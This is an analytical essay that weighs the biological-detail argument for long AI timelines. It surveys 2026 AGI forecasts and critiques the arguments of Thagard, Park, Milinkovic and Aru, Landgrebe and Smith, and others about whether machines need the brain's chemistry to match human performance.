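# Does human-level AI need the brain's chemistry? Weighing the biological case for long timelines

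## Who doubts that human-level AI is near, and the terms of the dispute

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does the full range of human cognitive work as well as people do. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though some define it more strictly than others. The leading systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple arithmetic units loosely modeled on nerve cells. A living brain also depends on hormones, on chemicals that change how whole populations of cells respond to their inputs, and on molecular machinery inside every cell. Artificial networks leave out nearly all of this.

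Some researchers conclude that human-level AI must be far off because it needs features of living brains that present systems lack. This biological-detail argument is about intelligence, meaning what a system can do, not consciousness. Much of the writing that ties minds to biology is about consciousness, so it bears on forecasts only indirectly, if at all.

How much the argument should lengthen a forecast depends partly on the forecast one starts from, and the published ones lie decades apart.

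### The forecasts in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

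The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from two different questions. Panelists were also forecasting what other panelists would say. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, objects to reading answers to such questions as plain probabilities of the event. One reply notes that pollsters often ask third-person questions like these to get more honest answers. Both points seem right, but for AGI the difference between predicting the panel's answers and predicting the event probably matters less than how AGI is defined.

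A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) traced about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to uncertainty within individual experts and about half to differences between them. The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. In spring 2026 its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of one Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

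AI Impacts, a research group, puts similar questions to a much larger number of people who publish at the main machine-learning venues. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its method. The group published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main numbers. The survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 round, respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round and 2061 in the 2016 round.

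A second AI Impacts question asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, and the 2024 respondents put even odds at 2098. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports later dates for earlier rounds, 2116 in 2023 and 2164 in the round before. Even so, 2098 is 56 years later than the median for the first question, which asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines would seem able to do every job, but different people answer the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so individual respondents are not contradicting themselves. The survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large and suspect that wording and definitions account for part of it. Any delay added for biology has to be compared with the 56 years that a change of question adds to the median.

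AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and included 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier companies, since those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. The answers also date from December 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

To count as the first general AI system in a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, a system must, among other things, be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasts on that question are therefore partly about robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out.

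On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI timelines, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that before 2028 there will be AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. That second milestone is much closer to human-level AI as defined above, and is more demanding than the one the Forecasting Research Institute uses.

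These numbers changed quickly, mostly because of one piece of evidence. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is now roughly twice as fast as it was in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the full model, when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, puts it in February 2027.

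This should not be dismissed, but the several methods are not independent confirmations, because most rely on the same estimate about one company or on the companies' own reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects some of those reports. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges, and OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure how much of the work AI now does, but they do not directly measure how much faster the research goes, which is what the forecasts need.

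80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and concluded that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts looks especially reliable. A reader who wants to adjust these forecasts for biology needs to define human-level AI first, because the biological-detail argument bears most directly on the claim that AI will match the *whole* range of human cognitive work. The argument may not apply to a superhuman AI researcher, since a system could be excellent at machine-learning research and still lack whatever the brain's chemistry is supposed to provide. Such a system could then shorten the search for what is missing.

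### What the doubters doubt

The most common objection to short timelines is that current methods lack something human-level AI needs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held that models trained mainly to predict text lack a working model of the physical world, and that people and animals build one from what they see and do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that networks generalise poorly outside their training data and need explicit symbolic reasoning alongside them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and complained among other things that models do not go on learning after training. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, a forum post, makes an argument similar to LeCun's. It contends that models cannot learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and that scaling will not fix this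 because models are not short of computing power or data.

Many researchers share the general suspicion. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American scholarly society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The news site Cybernews ran a much smaller poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, gives the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 52% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said that current methods suffice, and 26% said that they might.

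However, people's doubts about methods are a poor guide to when they expect AGI. In the same poll, 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which together is 66%. Since 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% of respondents must believe this and also believe that AGI is already here or at most five years off. The sample is tiny, so the exact share means little. But the two beliefs are consistent, because a field with this much money and talent may produce a breakthrough soon. Believing that something is missing justifies a longer forecast only when combined with a further premise about how hard the missing thing is to find or build.

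Other doubters expect limits on money, chips and electricity to slow progress, whether or not AI is missing an ingredient. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series on the economics of AI scaling, argues that recent gains came in large part from training models by trial and reward and from letting them compute for longer on each answer. Both get expensive fast, because each further step takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. If METR's estimate holds, Anthropic's progress had not slowed in this way by November 2026, but the estimate doesn't show what will happen once budgets stop multiplying.

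The philosopher Paul Thagard argues from hormones and brain chemistry that human-level AI is a long way off, and he is not alone in thinking that neuroscience should make forecasters cautious. The best-known sceptics, LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy, instead base their case on learning and architecture. It is hard to say how many doubters rely on biology. None of the percentages above, including the 76% and the 52%, measures support for the biological-detail argument. The AAAI figure is about scaling and the Cybernews figure is about breakthroughs, and a respondent who wants a breakthrough might have in mind a better memory, a new way of training, or the molecules at a synapse. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does give reasons. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of its members' written rationales, and in spring 2026 the institute also asked them which factors would enable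 or block AGI by 2040. Such answers could show how often forecasters have biology in mind.

### A doubt from the brain that does not depend on chemistry

Some arguments from neuroscience belong with the missing-method objection, and it helps to keep them separate from the biological-detail argument. For example, Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AGI needs an artificial counterpart of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that stores new facts and events. Park defines AGI as human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across all cognitive tasks and domains.

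The argument starts from two kinds of human memory. Explicit memory records facts and episodes, often after a single exposure, and a small cue can bring back a whole episode. Implicit memory builds skills and habits through repetition. Park holds that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind current AI assistants, learn only in the implicit way. Their internal settings shift slightly over many examples, activity spreads widely across the network, an error signal drives each change, and the output follows automatically from the prompt. In humans, long-term planning, knowing what one does not know, and abstract reasoning depend on explicit memory, so on this view LLMs will stay weak in these areas. One of the paper's examples is breaking a year-long project into daily tasks.

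Chemistry does appear in this account, but as something that networks already match. Dopamine, in the brain's habit circuits, strengthens one pathway when a reward exceeds expectation and another when it falls short. Park treats the error measure that drives a network's training as doing a similar job. What LLMs lack, on this account, is a mechanism, and the paper specifies it through eight computational requirements. One is that the system can store a pattern after one exposure and recover it at the very next step from a fragment. Another is that prediction error must not be the main driver of what the memory stores. For links between units the rule is

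ΔA_ij > 0 if units *i* and *j* are both active, and ΔA_ij ≤ 0 if *i* is active and *j* is not,

where A_ij is the strength of the link between the two. Units that fire together bind together, and the links from active units to silent ones weaken or stay as they are. No molecule appears anywhere in the list. Park in fact endorses substrate independence, the thesis that different physical materials can carry out the same cognitive function.

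The evidence that people need a hippocampus is very good. Patients with damage to it on both sides lose the ability to form explicit memories and struggle to imagine future scenes, and briefly silencing part of it with light disrupts recall in animals. The inference from people to machines is weaker, and Park's own discussion points to a possible problem with it. LLMs already do far more than human implicit memory could. Park attributes this to their having read more text than anyone could in a lifetime, and to training that computes an exact correction for every connection, an overhead no organism could sustain. But if engineers can take one memory system that far beyond its biological limits, then what a brain needs for a task is an uncertain guide to what a machine needs for it.

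The claim is also hard for outsiders to test because, as Park concedes, an LLM that now succeeds where it used to fail may have had similar cases added to its training data. As a cleaner test, the paper proposes training a model without any multiplication exercises, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and seeing whether it can multiply large numbers.

The remedy matters most to a forecaster. If Park is right, somebody has to build a memory module in software, and the paper reviews several attempts already under way. That might take a few years or several failed designs. If the strong form of the biological-detail argument is right, somebody has to reproduce chemical processes in detail or build machines from different materials, and the delay could be far longer.

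### Neurons, messengers and their time scales

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. The signal it sends is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that happens either in full or not at all. Axons end at synapses, narrow junctions with other cells. When a spike reaches a typical synapse, the axon releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. In the brain, glutamate is the main neurotransmitter that makes cells more likely to spike, and GABA is the main one that makes them less likely to.

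Artificial networks roughly imitate this point-to-point signalling, but the chemicals at the centre of this dispute work differently. A neuromodulator, such as dopamine, serotonin or noradrenaline, changes how neurons respond to their inputs, often across many cells at once. A neuropeptide is a small protein-like messenger that neurons release, often outside synapses, with slow and lasting effects. A hormone, such as cortisol, which rises under stress, travels in the blood and can reach distant cells, where it acts for minutes to days.

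The categories describe roles more than substances, and one molecule can play several roles. Oxytocin acts as a neuropeptide when neurons release it in the brain and as a hormone when the pituitary gland releases it into the blood. Acetylcholine carries fast signals from nerve to muscle but works largely as a neuromodulator in the cortex. Asking whether AI "needs acetylcholine" is therefore slightly confused, because the molecule does different jobs in different places.

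Glial cells are the brain's other main cell type, about as numerous as neurons. Some wrap axons in insulation, which speeds up spikes. Others, the astrocytes, clear used neurotransmitter out of synapses, help feed neurons, and send slow chemical signals. Neuroscientists still argue about how much those signals contribute to computation.

| Process | Rough time scale |
|---|---|
| Neurotransmitter molecules cross a synapse | microseconds |
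| A spike rises and falls | about a millisecond |
| A fast synapse excites or inhibits the next cell | a few to tens of milliseconds |
| A neuromodulator changes how a cell responds | tenths of a second to minutes |
| A calcium signal passes through an astrocyte | about a second to tens of seconds |
| A neuropeptide acts on the surrounding tissue | seconds to an hour or more |
| A hormone acts on distant cells | minutes to days |
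| A cell makes new proteins and rebuilds its synapses | hours to days |

A day is nearly a hundred billion times as long as a microsecond. Slow processes can matter a great deal to behaviour, as the effects of sleep loss show. But a quantity that drifts over minutes needs far fewer updates per second in a simulation than one that changes in milliseconds, which affects how much computation the detail would require.

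### The artificial neuron

The unit in an artificial network computes one line of arithmetic:

y = f(Σ w·x + b)

The x's are input numbers, each from another unit or from the data. Each input has a weight w, which can be positive or negative and represents the strength of a synapse. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a function f to the total. A common choice for f returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

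Suppose a unit has inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −1.2, and a bias of 0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.3. If the second weight were −2.0, the total would be −0.1. Because this is negative, the unit would output zero. Training a network means adjusting billions of weights, a little at a time, until the network's final outputs improve. In most deployed systems, the weights stay fixed after training.

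The formula for an artificial neuron leaves out a great deal of what happens in and around a living cell. It has no spikes or timing, only a number that loosely represents a firing rate. It simply adds up its inputs, whereas inputs to a real neuron interact along the dendrites before they reach the cell body. It has no equivalent of a chemical that spreads through a region and changes how all the units there respond. It also omits glia, blood supply, genes switching on and off, and synapses that keep changing while the network is running.

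The biological-detail argument begins with a list of omissions, but the list proves less than it may seem to. It describes a single unit, and a network of many units can do things that no single unit can. Modern language models also use operations beyond the formula for a single unit. One of these, attention, multiplies signals by one another, so that one part of the input can set how much influence another part has. Neurons also have to stay alive as well as contribute to thinking, and the list doesn't separate the omissions that matter for thinking from those that matter for keeping a cell alive.

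### Levels of description

Whether the omissions matter is a question about levels of description, which a kettle can illustrate. A litre of water at 20 °C takes a little under three minutes to boil in a 2-kilowatt kettle. Anyone can work this out from the amount of water, its temperature and the heater's power. The water contains about 10²⁵ molecules, but the calculation leaves out their individual positions and speeds. It works because a vast number of molecular arrangements share the same temperature, and they are interchangeable for the purpose of boiling. An abstraction is a simpler description that keeps what matters for a given function and drops the rest.

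Abstractions can fail by leaving something out. At 3,000 metres, water in a kettle boils at about 90 °C, some twenty seconds earlier than the three-number description predicts. Adding a fourth number, the air pressure, corrects the prediction without any need to describe the molecules. What needs to be added depends on the question. Predicting how the tea will taste requires knowing which minerals the water contains, and temperature and pressure don't help with that.

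In the early 1980s, the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction for brains between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Park's eight requirements describe a procedure. In its strong form, the biological-detail argument is that the procedure for human-level intelligence cannot be separated from the physical parts, so no description much simpler than the chemistry is enough. A weaker form is only that today's networks leave out a few things that matter, as the kettle calculation left out air pressure. If dopamine is like air pressure, an engineer might add it as one extra number per region of a network, but the job is far bigger if dopamine is more like the minerals in the tea, with the effect depending on exactly which molecules are where.

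## The argument from hormones and chemistry, premise by premise

The fullest statement of the biological-detail argument is Thagard's *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002). In the late 1990s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades, reasoning mainly from the speed of computer chips, which was doubling every 12 to 18 months. Thagard replied that they had misjudged what a brain does. Almost all computational models of the mind ignored the brain's molecules, and Thagard set out to show that a brain is a chemical computer as well as an electrical one.

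### From molecules to motivation

Thagard first argues that the chemical reactions inside a cell are computation in the strict mathematical sense. Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules from outside, which sets off reactions among the proteins within, and the cell may respond by releasing molecules of its own. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Some of these proteins work as switches, and a single enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage, which quickly amplifies a faint signal. To support his claim, Thagard cites a proof that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, the imaginary device that mathematicians use to define computation.

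These reactions change how a neuron responds to its inputs. When a hormone binds to a receptor, it starts a chain of reactions inside the cell that can alter the cell's membrane or its production of proteins. The neuron then spikes more or less readily in response to the same signals at its synapses.

Chemistry also changes which cells affect which. A neuron in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, can release a hormone that leads the adrenal glands above the kidneys to release others. These travel back in the blood and change how neurons elsewhere in the brain fire. Nitric oxide, a gas with very small molecules, spreads through tissue and can reach many neurons without passing through a synapse. Thagard also includes glial cells, although his figure of 10 to 50 per neuron is far too high.

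Chemical signaling also changes timing. A signal crosses one of the brain's rare electrical synapses in microseconds, while chemical messengers act over milliseconds to days. One receptor for glutamate opens only if glutamate has bound to it and earlier signals have shifted the cell's voltage. It therefore detects when the two coincide, which makes a simple kind of learning possible.

Most of this is sound biology, and Thagard is careful not to overstate what follows from it. He claims that chemistry gives mental processing a different style and speed. He grants that the brain might have evolved with purely electrical pathways. He also says that artificial networks have the same abstract computing power as Turing machines, so he isn't claiming that chemistry lets a brain compute something no digital computer could. If molecular processing is computation in the strict sense, a digital computer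 could in principle carry it out too. The open questions are how much computing power that would take and whether anybody needs to do it.

Thagard concedes that little direct evidence ties the highest-level thinking, the kind involved in problem solving, to specific neurotransmitters and neuromodulators. So he argues indirectly, from chemistry to emotion and then from emotion to thought.

The link between chemistry and emotion is easy to support. Oxytocin strengthens maternal behaviour and social bonding, another chemical messenger starts the stress response that contributes to fear and anxiety, and psychiatrists treat depression with drugs that act on serotonin and dopamine. Thagard supports the link between emotion and thought with studies in which people in a good mood classified things more flexibly and solved problems more creatively, which one theory attributes to dopamine. He also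 describes patients whose brain damage cut the connections between the neocortex, which handles the most abstract thinking, and the amygdala, which is important for emotion. Their verbal and mathematical abilities were intact, but they made very poor decisions. They also struggled to learn a card game in which healthy players came to avoid bad outcomes without knowing how they did it.

These patients are good evidence that people need emotion to decide well. They are much weaker evidence about chemistry, because Thagard describes the injury as removing connections between brain regions, and an artificial network can also have or lack connections. The mood studies show that a small gift or pleasant music changes how people use abilities they already have, which is far from showing that those abilities would disappear without a particular molecule.

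Thagard replies to Kurzweil's forecast that the brain has far more computing power than Kurzweil assumed, if one counts proteins as well as neurons. His other objection concerns software. Kurzweil and Moravec expected programs to evolve, with a computer generating many variants, keeping those that scored best and varying them again. This process needs a way to score the variants. Thagard argues that emotions do this in people by directing attention to what matters. Computers lack such built-in motivation, so he expects them to have trouble directing their problem solving when a task is not routine.

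Thagard allows that software might one day do for computers what emotions do for people, although he suspects that the loops among nerves, hormones and the immune system are too complex for anyone to program or for a human-made program to evolve. He also allows that engineers might build intelligent computers by other means, as IBM did when it combined clever software with very fast chips to beat the best human chess player. He expects such machines to be brilliant in special areas but not to have all the mental capacities of humans, least of all consciousness.

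### The four premises

As an argument about when human-level AI will arrive, the case needs four premises:

1. Chemistry matters to human cognition.
2. A machine that matches human cognition must reproduce what the chemistry does.
3. Only detailed modelling of the chemistry can reproduce it.
4. Such modelling is far off.

If all four premises are true, human-level AI is far off. Thagard does not set out the argument this way, and most of his evidence supports premise 1, which hardly anybody disputes and which the effects of alcohol are enough to establish.

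Premise 3 is much harder to find in Thagard's paper. He compares models to maps. A world map is enough to show that Italy is south of Switzerland, while a hiker in the Alps needs far more detail. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that models of the mind must go down to the molecular level. But a forecast of long timelines depends on something close to that claim, because otherwise an engineer could use a less detailed model. Thagard comes closest to defending it with his suspicion that the emotional system is too complex to program, which he presents only as a possibility.

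Premises 2 and 3 also share an ambiguous phrase, "what the chemistry does". Adrenaline is one of Thagard's examples. When a person is frightened, the adrenal glands release it, the liver puts glucose into the blood, the heart beats faster, and the large muscles get more energy. "What adrenaline does" could mean those events, or it could mean adrenaline's job, which is to get the animal ready to act now and put everything else off.

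If the phrase means the job, premise 2 is plausible, since any capable agent needs some way to put urgent matters first, but premise 3 is doubtful, because a simpler mechanism might do the same job. If the phrase means the molecular events, premise 3 is true almost by definition, but premise 2 becomes less plausible, because a machine with no muscles has no use for extra glucose. The argument works only if both premises are true on the same reading. That could happen if the job is so intricate that nothing simpler than the chemistry can do it. A defender of long timelines has to show this, and further evidence that hormones affect thinking will not be enough.

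The same goes for motivation. A standard of success can guide a system well even if it comes from outside. Thagard is right that people had to give evolving programs such a standard, and engineers who train models by trial and reward still supply one. But evolution set the human standard too, by making sugar pleasant and burns painful. It is unclear whether engineers can specify a standard rich enough for the full range of human work, and chemistry is only one of the things that might make that hard.

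### Three conclusions

Even if the argument from chemistry is sound, it might show that any of three different things is far off. The first is brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. The second is matching human performance, which means doing the tasks a human brain can do, by any method. The third is machine consciousness, which would mean there is something it is like to be a machine.

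IBM's chess computer beat the world champion in 1997 without copying anybody's brain, and hardly anyone believes that it experienced anything.

The forecasts of human-level AI described earlier are about performance, not whether a system works as a brain does or feels anything. The difficulty of copying a brain should therefore lengthen timelines only if copying is the only or quickest route to that performance. Doubts about machine consciousness are relevant only if some human cognitive work requires consciousness. That is possible, but anyone who claims it should say which work, so that others can check whether machines fail at it.

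Thagard draws all three conclusions in a few lines near the end of his paper. He says that the human brain may be hard for AI to duplicate, that a computer built by other means should not be expected to have every human mental capacity, and that it certainly should not be expected to have anything like human consciousness. His evidence is most directly about copying the brain, and it bears on performance only through premises 2 and 3.

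People can also confuse two views of what biology contributes to the mind. One philosopher might hold that living tissue adds something beyond any function it performs. This would rule out conscious computers without affecting their performance. Another might hold that only living tissue can perform the functions, which would limit computers' performance as well. Only the second view supports longer timelines, and it needs evidence about particular functions.

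### Biology and consciousness

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness at the outset by asking whether AI systems can be conscious as well as intelligent. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Someone could fully accept this argument and still expect human-level AI next year.

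Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have a more detailed theory, which they call biological computationalism. They identify two features of living brains that conventional computers lack. The first is hybrid computation, in which discrete events such as spikes and smoothly varying quantities such as ion flows and electric fields keep influencing each other. The second is that a brain's levels can't be cleanly separated. Everything from the channels in a cell's membrane to the activity of the whole organ interacts, under tight energy limits. A programmer, by contrast, can ignore transistors because engineers designed each level of a computer to hide the details of the one below.

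If the lack of clean levels runs deep enough, it would be the best support so far for premise 3, since there would be no simpler level at which to describe what a brain does. But Milinkovic and Aru's conclusion is about consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, points out that they do not restrict consciousness to living things. On their view, a device made of other materials could in principle be conscious if it computed in the biological style. In The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, Milinkovic accepts that scaling up current AI systems improves their performance and denies only that it would make them conscious.

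The wording of the debate makes it easy to miss the difference between cognition and consciousness. *Biological computation* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru's own summary for Research in Estonia, describes their opponents as explaining *cognition* through abstract information processing, but later in the same sentence the promised result is *consciousness*. A reader who wants to know what machines will be able to do could easily mistake the theory for an answer.

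*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) raises the good objection that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully shown why these features should make up consciousness, when they might only accompany it in living things. The objection is stronger when applied to intelligence. There is no agreed test for consciousness, but if a digital system does a task, the task evidently does not require whatever the system lacks.

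Gerard Marx, a chemist at the company MX Biotech, and Chaim Gilon, an emeritus professor of chemistry at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that nobody can call electronic devices conscious or intelligent. In a review from August 2026, they propose that brains store memories chemically, in the mesh of proteins and sugars around the cells. Metal ions and neurotransmitters in this mesh would record whether an experience was pleasant, reassuring or frightening. Piacente (2026) explains in *¿De qué está hecho un pensamiento?* that, in this theory, thought arises when the brain recovers such a record and gives it meaning. Electronic devices have no chemical messengers, so Marx and Gilon call them "demotive", their own word for lacking emotion.

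This is mostly a dispute about the word "intelligent", though it sounds like a direct challenge to forecasts of human-level AI. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Kan AI ooit denken zoals jij?*, a Dutch press report, Marx and Gilon do not deny that AI can do more and more, but they hold that clever behaviour differs from the biological mechanism behind memory, feeling and consciousness. They would not count a "demotive" machine that did all human cognitive work as intelligent, but such a machine would still fulfil the forecasts.

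The support for their theory is also thin. Welingelichte Kringen notes that Marx and Gilon ran no experiments, propose no test that could refute their model, and rely heavily on their own earlier work. Marx discloses that his company wants to develop "memory materials" and devices. Jun Nagai, who studies astrocytes in mice at RIKEN in Japan, thinks it is too early to count these cells as part of the memory trace. He says the strongest evidence still points to neurons as its core. Nobody has measured whether astrocytes record the emotion that goes with a memory.

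The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski also links the body's chemistry to consciousness in *The brain is not a computer*. She argues that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too entangled with the rest of the body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic of computing. The point about yes-or-no logic is weak, because computers routinely use binary digits to represent smoothly varying quantities, such as air temperature, as finely as anyone needs. Her more interesting evidence comes from the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, who trace consciousness to the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain. Solms holds that animals and people can be conscious even without a cortex, the outer part of the brain, whose newest region handles reasoning and language. If he is right, a creature can be conscious with very little capacity to reason. That wouldn't show that anything can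 reason well without being conscious, but it would make the two seem less closely linked, and so make it harder to argue that machines will reason poorly because they feel nothing.

### Energy, programs and the difficulty of copying

Thagard returned to the subject in 2022 with an argument about energy. He argues that real information processing takes energy, and that how a system gets and uses energy depends on what it is made of. He concludes that information processing depends on the material, so substrate independence fails as a general thesis. By "depends" he means that a change in the material causes important changes in the processing. He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, since dependence may not carry over from one step to the next, and he allows that substrate independence may hold in special cases.

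The differences in energy use are large. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the ordinary computers of the time. That is about the output of a nuclear power plant, and 25 million times what a brain uses. Chips that imitate neurons more closely would need much less. Such differences are decisive for animals, which die if they think too slowly or need too much food.

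However, a company that builds AI can buy electricity, and a calculation gives the same answer on an efficient chip as on an inefficient one. Energy use affects how much a given level of performance costs, and therefore when it becomes affordable. The energy argument does not show that this performance requires glucose or hormones. Thagard says that his argument does not make AI impossible, and that engineers might achieve full AI while ignoring how human minds work. He is much more doubtful that people will be able to upload their minds to computers, or that computers will be conscious. So the energy argument mainly supports the conclusions about copying minds and about consciousness, and is relevant to the conclusion about performance only because of cost.

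In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from his 2026 book, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain is not a computer. A computer is programmable, meaning that a user can give it instructions and it will follow them. Brette argues that nobody can program a brain in this way. Evolution doesn't do it by setting the strengths of synapses, because genes specify proteins and constrain development but don't contain a map of the brain. Learning isn't programming either, because synapses change according to their own laws, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess.

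Brette also responds to a classic 1940s result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed that a network of simple on-off units can carry out any logical function, given the right connection strengths. But someone outside the network has to choose those strengths. Brette points out that a heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, but that this doesn't make the heap a computer.

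This usefully corrects a loose way of talking, but it gives no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later. A system can do a brain's tasks whether or not "computer" is the right word for a brain. Artificial networks also fit Brette's description of programming rather poorly, since their weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. His argument does have some relevance to copying a brain, because if synapses keep changing while the brain works, a copy has to include the laws by which they change as well as a snapshot of their strengths.

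Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that devices would need new computing paradigms "to replicate us", partly because neurons do more than transistors. This too is mainly an argument about copying the brain. Kirkpatrick also claims that mathematicians produce proofs of theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. If that were true of all possible computers, it would limit what machines can do. But the claim comes from mathematical logic and doesn't depend on whether brains contain hormones.

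### An argument against matching performance

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is impossible, not just far off. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. The human brain is a complex system, and no such model of a complex system is possible, so human-level AI is impossible.

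In this argument, a "complex" system is technically one whose behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging that behaviour over space and time loses information. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no predictive model can fit data from such a system. Chemistry is at most one source of this complexity, so their argument is broader than Thagard's. Their claim that emulation is the only way serves as both premise 2 and premise 3, and a claim of impossibility replaces premise 4.

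Rapaport objects that they have shown only that current mathematics is inadequate. They review the kinds of model now available but do not prove that no others are possible. He adds that experts on complex systems whom they cite describe such systems as algorithmic and deny that they are incomprehensible. This reply defeats the claim of impossibility, but it should not reassure a forecaster much, because human-level AI could still be a very long way off if it required a new branch of mathematics.

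Rapaport's other objection matters more for timelines. He distinguishes simulation, which produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces the steps in between. He sees no reason why emulation should be necessary, as Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires. They demand, for example, that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that, and it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

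The demand for prediction also seems mistaken because a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what any particular person would have said. A climate model, for example, produces realistic storms and seasons even though it cannot predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day ten years from now. Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and they claim that no source of text could supply adequate training material for it. Language models have since learned to converse fluently by training on text. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that fluency falls short of mastery, but they would then have to say what the machines still cannot do.

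Rapaport also asks whose brain an emulation would reproduce, since there is no generic human brain. People's abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to perform within the human range. That is easier than reproducing one brain exactly, and engineers can use any method that works.

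## What the chemistry does in real nervous systems

Almost no one disputes premise 1, that chemistry matters to human cognition. A forecaster also needs to know what the chemicals do. Chemicals have three kinds of job. A chemical can support the tissue by keeping cells alive or letting them grow. It can set a mode, changing how a circuit responds to its inputs. Or it can carry a message, in which case it matters which cell releases it, when, and which cell it reaches.

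One way to tell these jobs apart is by what it would take to replace the chemical. If a steady dose restores an ability, the chemical was probably supporting the tissue. If its level has to rise and fall with circumstances but can be the same across a whole region, it was setting a mode. If it has to reach particular cells at particular moments, it was carrying a message.

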